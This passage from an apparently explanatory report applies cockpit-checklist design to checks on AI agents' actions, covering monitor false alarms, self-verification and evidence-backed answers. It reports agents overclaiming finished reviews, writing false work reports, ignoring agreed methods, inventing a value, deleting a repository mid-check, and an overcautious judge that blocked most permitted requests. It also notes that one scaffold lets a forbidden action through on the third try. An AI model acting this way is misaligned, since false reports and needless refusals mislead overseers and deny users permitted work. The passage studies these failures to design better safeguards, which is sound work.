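- a program that works out facts from the records, such as how many hours ago the customer booked.

Suppose that a customer wants to cancel an economy booking made 13 days ago without insurance, and the airline has not cancelled the flight. The policy does not allow it. JevAct would handle the agent's mistake as follows:

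1. The agent proposes a call that cancels the booking.
2. The scaffold holds the call because it would change something. Calls that only read go straight through.
3. The program finds that the booking is more than 24 hours old and meets none of the other three conditions.
4. A separate model called Kev estimates the probability of "yes" for each question. The scaffold counts an answer as "no" only if that probability is 5 percent or less.
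5. The scaffold discards the proposal and tells the agent which rule the call would break.
6. The agent proposes something else, such as explaining to the customer why it cannot cancel. If it believes the call was correct, it can submit it again.

The scaffold can send back two proposals in a row, but it carries out the third without a check so that a faulty check cannot block the agent forever. If an agent keeps proposing a forbidden cancellation, the scaffold will therefore carry it out on the third try. A developer would probably want a stricter limit for irreversible actions.

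JevAct can also check hand-offs, in which the agent transfers the customer to a human or says that nothing more can be done. For each kind of problem, the checklist lists the steps the agent should try before giving up. Kev judges from the conversation whether someone has tried, verified or ruled out each step. If a required step is still open, the scaffold sends the agent back once.

*Think Before You Act* says the most important line in the instructions for writing the checklist is that a condition nobody has discussed does not count as ruled out. Without that line, the step "enable roaming" came with an exception for customers who were not travelling, and it looked settled even when nobody had asked whether the customer was travelling. That treats an assumption as evidence, as a pilot does when answering "checked" without looking. With the line, asking whether the customer is travelling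 becomes a separate step.

The researchers then removed any question that led Kev to confidently find a violation in more than 10 percent of a tool's logged calls. Real violations are rare, so they assumed that the question was at fault. This removed 17 of the 86 airline questions.

### What JevAct changed

The main test used τ²-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer under a company's policy. The test included 114 telecom tasks, mostly about fixing a customer's phone, and 50 airline tasks. Each model attempted every task three times with JevAct and three times in an ordinary loop. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in all three runs with each method.

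| Model | Telecom, ordinary loop | Telecom, JevAct | Airline, ordinary loop | Airline, JevAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.4 | 17.5 | 36 | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3 | 31.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.5 | 80.7 | 72 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.6 | 82.5 | not tested | not tested |
| gpt-oss-20b | 28.1 | 34.2 | 48 | 44 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28.9 | 51.8 | 42 | 50 |
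| Qwen3.8-27B | 57.9 | 81.6 | 74 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.5 | 68.4 | 68 | 66 |

All eight models improved on the telecom tasks, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, going from 39.5 to 80.7 percent. Opus 5.5, the strongest without JevAct, could already solve nearly every task at least once in three tries, so it improved by solving them more consistently.

On the airline tasks, four models improved and two got worse. The average gain was 3 points, equivalent to one and a half tasks. JevAct ran without its hand-off check on these tasks because, in earlier tests, the check had flagged 26 percent of the hand-offs in cases that the agent otherwise solved. Airline agents often have to refuse requests, so giving up is probably the right answer more often there than in phone repair.

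JevAct adds a program, a second model, a hand-off checklist and extra attempts. These comparisons test them all together, so any of them could account for a gain. The telecom gain also disappeared when the researchers had a different model play the customer (a change of −1.8 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −7.9 to 4.4). They had revised the telecom checklist after reviewing results, which may have fitted it to the test.

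Another result makes the telecom scores hard to interpret. With a smaller version of Kev, Opus 4.6 solved 97.4 percent of the tasks in all three runs, 16.7 points more than with the standard version. This difference is as large as the average gain, but the two versions agreed on 97 percent of 609 recorded hand-offs, and the smaller one judged them no better overall.

The researchers tried to separate the effects of the airline check's parts, using GPT-4.1 and one run per task. The model solved 50 percent of the tasks without JevAct, 57 percent with Kev's questions alone, 68 percent with the program alone and 72 percent with both. Sending back every write call once, whether right or wrong, left the score at 50 percent. With only 50 tasks, the difference between 68 and 72 percent means little, but most of the improvement seems to come from the program.

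The content of the objection therefore mattered for GPT-4.1, but it may not have for gpt-oss-120b. In a separate comparison with three runs per task, gpt-oss-120b benefited as much from having to reconsider every write call, or randomly chosen calls, as it did from the full check. Some agents apparently benefit from any second look at their own work, much as a do-confirm crew does.

JevAct's questions also revealed no problem in 42 of the 101 incorrect write calls that the researchers examined, because the questions covered the airline's policy and not the customer's particular request. Anthropic found a related problem in auto mode. For most of the dangerous actions that its second model let through, the model had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to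 let it overwrite the project's history.

### Checking commands and edits with code alone

Some mistakes are simple enough for a program to catch without a second model. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) tested a program that inspects shell commands before they run. The program checks that each command follows the shell's grammar, that the tool it names is installed, and that the tool accepts the options given. The third check compares each option with a list extracted from the tool's help text.

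The test set contained 1,986 valid commands and 7,944 invalid ones. The program caught 95.8 percent of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10 percent of the valid ones. All 198 false alarms came from the third check, which failed to find a real option in the help text. The other two checks raised no false alarms. They caught half of the invalid commands because the test had equal numbers of four kinds of error, and these checks catch two of those kinds perfectly.

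When the program abstained on the most ambiguous type of option, false alarms fell to 7 percent and it still caught 95.8 percent of the errors. Althoubi proposes blocking a command only when its grammar or the tool's name is wrong, and warning the agent when an option looks suspicious.

An agent usually learns of an invalid command from an error message, but a misplaced edit may not produce one. Suppose an agent reads a file and plans to replace lines 40 to 52, but someone then adds a line near the top. The edit now overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. In Althoubi's tests, a one-line shift caused edits addressed by line number to corrupt 99.1 percent of files without any error.

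Edits that quote the exact text they replace never landed in the wrong place, because the program rejects an edit if it cannot find one clear match. A version of this check that also accepted very close matches made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials. On simple edits to files that had changed, this version applied about 51 percent correctly, while a more permissive method applied 98 percent correctly and silently misplaced about 2 percent.

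These checks establish only that an action is valid and that an edit goes where the agent intended. A correctly typed command can still delete the wrong folder. Althoubi also created the errors artificially. All 51 commands and edits from a real model were valid, so the study does not show how often agents make the mistakes that the checks catch.

### The cost of false alarms

A 10 percent false-alarm rate sounds tolerable, but most of an agent's actions are fine. Suppose that an agent proposes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are bad, and that a check catches 90 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest:

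20 × 0.9 = 18 true alarms

980 × 0.1 = 98 false alarms

The check misses only two bad actions, but fewer than one in six of its alarms are correct. In its own test, 97.5 percent of the alarms from Althoubi's program were correct. That program looked far more reliable because four out of five commands in its test were invalid.

The next table applies several measured rates to the same 1,000 actions. The rates come from tests of different kinds of mistake, so the table shows the effect of false alarms but does not rank the checks. Auto mode's second model first runs a quick check that leans towards blocking, then a slower one that reconsiders whatever the first flagged.

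| Check | Bad actions caught, of 20 | False alarms, of 980 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Althoubi, all three command checks | 19 | 98 | 16% |
| Althoubi, grammar and tool name only | 10 | 0 | 100% |
| JevAct, Kev's answers without the program | 6 | 12 | 34% |
| Auto mode, first stage | 19 | 83 | 18% |
| Auto mode, both stages | 17 | 4 | 81% |

Auto mode's second stage removes about 79 false alarms and lets two more bad actions through. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls but misses on only 52 dangerous actions, so the catch rate is much less certain than the false alarm rate. If only one action in 1,000 were bad, even this check would raise about five false alarms for each correct one.

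How much a false alarm matters depends on whether the agent or a person has to deal with it. In auto mode, the agent gets the refusal with a reason and usually finds another way, so Anthropic says a false alarm results in a single retry. The scaffold asks a person to step in after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. An agent that did nothing wrong would reach 20 refusals after about 5,000 checked actions if the false-alarm rate were 0.4 percent, but after only about 200 if it were 10 percent.

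Developers can also reduce costs by examining only some actions closely. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) used a small model to score each step that a coding agent proposed. The scaffold asked for alternatives and picked the best only when the score was low, which happened on 3.4 percent of steps. The agent solved 77.2 percent of tasks, compared with 75.5 percent without the check, but this gain was about as large as the variation between runs. The check raised the cost by 9 percent, not counting the small model, while having the agent compare alternatives at every step more than tripled the cost and brought no improvement. The evidence is therefore stronger for the saving than for the gain in tasks solved.

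False alarms do more harm when they go to a person, because people stop reading them. Claude Code's older default was to ask the user to approve commands and file changes one by one, and users approve 97 percent of these requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

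Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. But the decline over a session fits pilots' experience with checklists when everything is nearly always in order. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Asking them less often should help, but even early in a session the testers missed about five in six dangerous commands. Users reject 39 percent of the whole plans Claude shows them, which suggests they engage more with these, although they may be rejecting plans they merely dislike.

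## Which design rules suit agents

Most design rules for cockpit checklists guard against specific weaknesses in pilots. A rule suits agents if they have the same weakness, or if the rule helps them for some other reason.

| Rule | Weakness in pilots | Do agents share it? | Form in a pre-action checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie the list to an event | Forgetting to start it | Yes, if the model has to remember | The scaffold starts it at each write call |
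| Do-confirm | Missing a step in the flow | Yes | Check the finished proposal |
| Few items | Boredom and haste | Models lose accuracy, code does not | Still few, to limit false alarms and delay |
| Critical items first | Interruptions | Code no, models inconsistently | Put first what later items depend on |
| State the value | Answering from habit | Yes | Give the value and the record that holds it |
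| Independent answerer | Seeing what one expects | Yes | Use a checker that gathers its own evidence |
| Place marker | Losing the place | Models sometimes, scaffolds no | Record which version each answer covers |
| Completion call | Believing the list is finished | Yes | The scaffold works it out from the items |
| Sensed state | Misreading a control | Yes | A program compares the values |

Two other rules serve no purpose for a program that looks up values by name. One has pilots touch each control, which keeps their eyes on it. The other has them follow the panel layout, which saves them from looking back and forth.

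### Agents omit steps too

*AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on emergencies in two light aircraft, a Cessna 172S and a Piper PA-44. Each model acted as the pilot monitoring in a simulated cockpit, using software tools to read instruments and set switches. The 73 tasks included restarting an engine and handling an electrical fire, and each model attempted every task three times. A run succeeded only if the model met every goal without breaking a safety rule from the aircraft's handbook.

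The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in 72.6 percent of its runs, but it succeeded in all three runs on only 53.4 percent of the tasks. The weakest model succeeded in 12.3 percent of runs. Of the 1,604 failed runs, 1,068 met every critical goal but missed other goals, 516 missed a critical goal, and 20 met all the goals but broke a safety rule.

When a model left out a step, it had often carried out the same step in another run of the same task. This was true of 44 to 89 percent of each model's omissions, and of more than half for ten of the 12 models. The models evidently could do these steps but did them inconsistently, much like a pilot who misses an item in a familiar flow.

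Yuan and colleagues told the models to recall the procedure from their own knowledge, and gave them neither its text nor a tool for looking it up. The results therefore measure how often models omit steps when working from memory, not how well they use a checklist. A real crew would read most of these steps from a card or handbook.

A written list would probably prevent many of the omissions, but some failures had another cause. The researchers examined 557 failed runs by four of the models, and in 39 percent of them the model justified an action that contradicted the handbook. In one electrical fire, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose to leave the standby battery connected, so the fire never went out. It read the fire warning five more times, wrote that the light "might just stay lit until we reset things", and restored the power. A checklist item for the battery would have helped only if the model had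 followed it instead of its own reasoning.

### Starting the check

The Detroit crew forgot to start a checklist while busy with other work. Models can forget instructions in a similar way. *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, a 2026 study modelled on research into human memory for intentions, tested whether three models followed a formatting instruction while doing another task. Compliance fell by 2 to 21 percent, and it fell most for instructions about the end of the reply. A more prominent reminder restored compliance to 90–100 percent. The tests covered single replies, so they do not show how much models forget over a long job.

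Coding agents also seldom check their work as they go. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, found that agents followed only 6 to 14 percent of their edits with a recognizable check before editing again or finishing. Reminders to check helped a little, and their exact timing hardly mattered. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, a reminder straight after an edit raised the average score by 3.5 points, and one sent a few turns later raised it by 3.8.

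Agents are better at remembering to check a finished solution. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), Luo, Wei and colleagues followed ten agents on Terminal-Bench and found that once the agents had a complete solution, they began a check 99.5 percent of the time. This rate may depend on the scaffold, since LangChain's agent often stopped without testing anything.

The scaffold receives each proposed write call, so it can start the pre-action checklist without relying on the model to start it. This removes the kind of failure that occurred at Detroit. The developer still has to make sure the scaffold recognizes every call that can change something.

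### Read-do and do-confirm for agents

Companies already write procedures for office work that resemble long read-do lists. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,811 tasks based on ten imitations of such procedures, which a language model wrote and people checked. The tasks include classifying dangerous goods and reviewing flagged posts. Two agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 27 and 48 percent of the tasks. The agents sometimes skipped steps or filled gaps with guesses. For example, when a tool for calculating a user's trust score failed, one agent made up a score.

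Those percentages are now mostly of historical interest. *One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) quotes later SOP-Bench results, in which the best scores range from 57 to 100 percent, depending on the type of work.

Schabert and Peters also ran something close to a test of read-do. Four models worked through tasks from 13 SOP-Bench procedures in two ways. In one, the model had the whole procedure in its instructions. In the other, a server released one step at a time, each after the model had reported a result for the previous step.

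When the models could see the whole procedure, they sometimes gave the right answer without carrying out the required steps. On the procedure for verifying a business, 31 to 49 percent of each model's correct answers came from runs that skipped the required checks. Across all procedures, correct answers reached this way made up 2.1 to 4.5 percent of trials. Showing the models one step at a time reduced this to 0.2 to 0.3 percent.

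The effect on accuracy depended on the model. The smallest, Ministral 3 8B, gained 6.5 points on a measure that counts only correct answers from runs that followed the procedure. The three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 points of overall accuracy, perhaps because they could no longer look ahead or correct a mistake in the procedure.

The gain in compliance is less certain than it looks. A run counted as following the procedure if the model used at least half of the expected tools. When Schabert and Peters required all of them, two of the larger models did slightly worse when given one step at a time. They had also used records from the step-by-step version to correct the procedures before the main test.

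Clear wording made a bigger difference than either format. One model's score rose from 61 to 83 percent when the researchers rewrote the procedures to name the exact tool for each step, the thresholds for each decision and the exceptions. Just adding words such as "MUST" had almost no effect.

Read-do checklists therefore seem to suit small models and work where a company has to prove that someone carried out each step. A capable agent can plan its own work, as a practised pilot does in a flow, and the scaffold can then confirm the result before carrying out a write call, though the value of that check depends on who does it.

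### Who should answer

Agents are poor judges of their own work. In tests by Luo and colleagues, agents checking their own solutions caught 61 percent of the wrong ones and passed 90 percent of the correct ones. When they found no error, the solution was right only 51.5 percent of the time.

These averages imply that about 31 in every 100 first solutions were correct. The agents' checks would pass about 28 of those and about 27 of the 69 wrong ones. Passing the check therefore raised the chance that a solution was right from about one in three to one in two. When agents reported an error, they were right 93 percent of the time, but they repaired only half of the errors they found.

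Zhang and colleagues compared self-checking with review by a separate model. They tested 17 designs with seven coding models on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified (a set of real software problems). The table shows the range of average gains in percentage points.

| Kind of check | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | Cost compared with no added check |
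|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 times |
| Reminders during the work | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 times |
| Same agent rechecks at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | Up to 1.76 times |
| Separate model reviews the work | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

Separate review was the most consistent, although the best self-check nearly matched it on SWE-bench Verified at a higher cost. The reviewer was a cheap model, so its advantage probably came less from ability than from starting afresh and running its own tests. In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern for dates that passed the agent's own tests. The reviewer then tried a line in which the date came before the internet address. The pattern missed the date, and the agent fixed it.

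The reviewer can be the same model as the builder. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a fresh session of the same model did better than the builder's own tests on 11 planted faults, worse on one, and equally well on 34. A checker from another company did worse than the fresh session on 13 faults and better on none. *VeriHarness*, a 2026 paper on same-model checking, explains that the checker has a narrower job and can look up evidence for one specific claim. Developers can also give the checker tests written by people and lessons from earlier failures.

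Other results favour mixing models. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work. Two reviews by the original model, each in a fresh session, found 43 percent of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by a different model raised the figure to 57 percent. However, two reviews by the different model did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the different model may simply have been the better reviewer.

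A second checker adds less the more mistakes it shares with the first, as with two looks at the same flaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors if they were individually accurate or came from the same developer. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 models and found that both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 13.3 percent of the time.

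A developer can't do much about what the agent and the checker learned in training, but can control what the checker sees. If the checker sees only the agent's account of the work, any false statement in that account can mislead both models.

### Answers that come with evidence

Degani and Wiener wanted pilots to state a value because they can say "checked" out of habit. Agents also report checks they did not make. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of billing software. The agent left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete reviews, it either claimed to have read everything or did not mention the unread files.

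Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects the researchers planted, compared with 32 percent for agents that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding on purpose and warn against applying these rates to all agent work.

False reports are common in ordinary use too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 percent of 435 reports from real programming sessions.

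Sometimes an agent even agrees to a method and then ignores it. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) told six models to open files one at a time, and none did so under default conditions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction in all ten of its sessions and broke it in all ten. When Shin removed the tools for processing files in bulk, compliance rose to 75 percent. The models were older and the paper has a single author, but the remedy is still useful, because a scaffold can remove a shortcut instead of asking the model not to use it.

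A checklist item that asks an agent to state a value is a weak safeguard, because the agent can make the value up, as the SOP-Bench agent did with the trust score. A better item names the record that holds the value, and the scaffold reads that record itself.

A model may see a system's actual value and still not notice that the value is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites tests in which agents flagged an explicit tool error in 91 percent of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 59 percent. In AeroCopilotBench, DeepSeek-V4-Pro explained away even the obvious fire warning. A program that compares two values won't overlook a mismatch or explain it away, which may be why code contributed most in JevAct's airline test. However, someone still has to supply the right expected value, as with a sensed cockpit checklist.

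### Length and order

Pilots rush long lists or stop reading them. A program can run 50 checks as carefully as five, but each one is another chance to stop a good action by mistake. Suppose that each item wrongly fails one good action in 100, independently of the others. The formula that gave the chance of an omission in a long cockpit list now gives the chance of at least one false alarm:

- 5 items: 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 5 percent
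- 20 items: 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent
- 50 items: 1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 percent

Each item also takes time, particularly if it calls another model or searches a large database.

An overcautious check can keep an agent from completing most permitted requests. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) tested safeguards on SOPBench, a customer-service benchmark unrelated to SOP-Bench. A second model that judged every call stopped 98 percent of forbidden requests, but the agent completed only 24 percent of permitted ones. With the rules in the agent's instructions instead, 94 percent of forbidden requests were stopped and the agent completed 64 percent of permitted ones. On the banking tasks, a program enforcing formal rules stopped every forbidden request, and the agent completed 70 percent of permitted ones, the same as with no rules.

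Models get worse at following instructions as the list grows longer. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an experiment by Jaroslawicz and colleagues with 10 to 500 simultaneous rules, in which the performance of the strongest of 20 models was steady up to a point and then declined sharply. In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026), nearly all models did noticeably worse with more than 15 requirements. In such tests, one reply must satisfy many requirements at once. A scaffold can avoid some of this difficulty by prompting the model about each item separately.

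The argument for putting critical items first is that an interruption may cut a checklist short. A program normally runs its checks without interruption, so their order matters only if one check depends on the result of another. The evidence conflicts on how order affects lists in a model's instructions. Most models in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* followed early items more reliably, but Claude and Gemini models did better on later ones. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent link between an item's position and compliance in lists of up to ten. In Shin's experiments, the content of an instruction explained about four times as much of the variation as its position. Developers who rely on such a list would have to test the order on their own model.

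### Keeping the place and finishing

A scaffold can store every answer, so it doesn't lose its place the way a pilot with a paper card can. Models that track their own progress are less reliable. In AeroCopilotBench, some listed a step and then skipped it, or wrongly reported at the end that they had done it.

A stored answer can still go out of date. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tested agents on building other agents, found six reports on newly built software that contradicted the records. In four of them, the agent said that code worked or that it had verified the code, although the final version had never run. GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run. Each answer should therefore specify exactly what it covers, and should become void if any of that changes.

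A check before a write call should only read, because the check itself can make unwanted changes. In one task used by Zhang and colleagues, an agent with extra instructions to verify its work deleted a code repository to prepare for another test. This removed a component that the task required, and the agent failed, though it had passed without the extra instructions.

Agents are also too quick to report that a job is complete. Yang and colleagues analysed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them, and 69 percent had overstated success. One agent edited some code and said the change ensured that a database's tables would exist, but the new routine discarded every command because each one began with a comment.

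Agents' reports are more trustworthy when they admit failure than when they claim completion. In two parts of the AgentSWE test, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The scaffold, rather than the agent, should therefore determine when a checklist is complete, by confirming that every item has a passing answer that is still valid.

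### A checklist for deleting database records

Suppose a user asks an agent to delete customer accounts from a company's live database if they are closed and were last used before 2020. The agent writes a command with both conditions. The scaffold searches with those conditions without deleting anything and finds 1,240 accounts. It shows the user the command, the number of accounts and some examples, and the user approves.

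The trigger is any call that would delete records from the live database. The agent's own login can only read, so it cannot delete anything without going through the scaffold. A program answers all five items:

| Item | Expected value | Source of evidence | What voids the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Database | Live customer database | Name returned by the database server | A new connection |
| 2. Command | Identical to the approved one | Scaffold's record of the approval | Any edit to the command |
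| 3. Accounts selected | The 1,240 approved account numbers | New search with the command's conditions | Any change to the customer accounts |
| 4. Selected accounts with unpaid invoices | 0 | Billing records | Any change to their invoices |
| 5. Backup | Every selected account, in its current form | Test copy restored from the backup | Any change to those accounts |

The database check comes first because the other answers are useless if the agent is connected to the wrong database. If that check passes, the scaffold runs the other four even if one fails, so it can report every problem to the agent at once. If an item gets no answer, for example because the backup system doesn't respond, it counts as failed. By contrast, a takeoff warning that loses power stays silent.

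After a failure, the scaffold deletes nothing and sends the agent the expected and actual values. A corrected call starts again at item 1. After a second failure, the scaffold stops and asks the user, because a wrong deletion may be impossible to undo completely. JevAct instead lets a third attempt through unchecked.

If all five items pass, the scaffold locks the accounts and their invoices so that nobody else can change them. It then repeats items 3 and 4 before deleting the accounts. The repeat catches anything that has changed since the first check, as a second flap check does before takeoff.

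In one version of a job, the agent submits the approved command. In another version of the same job, the command takes too long, so the agent simplifies it by dropping the condition that the account is closed.

| Item | Approved command | Simplified command |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Database | Live customer database: pass | Live customer database: pass |
| 2. Command | Identical: pass | One condition missing: fail |
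| 3. Accounts selected | The approved 1,240: pass | 18,406: fail |
| 4. Unpaid invoices | 0: pass | 212: fail |
| 5. Backup | All 1,240 present: pass | All 18,406 present: pass |
| **Result** | Scaffold deletes 1,240 accounts | Scaffold deletes nothing |

The simplified command would have passed a syntax check, and the database would have run it without an error. An agent that expected a large number might have accepted 18,406 as plausible. None of the five items would help if the user had asked for the wrong accounts.

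The agent restores the missing condition and submits the approved command again. But one customer has reopened an account in the meantime, so the new search finds only 1,239 accounts. Item 3 fails, and because this is the second failure, the scaffold asks the user. This is a false alarm, since the command would not have deleted the reopened account. The user approves the new list, and the scaffold runs all five items again and deletes the 1,239 accounts.
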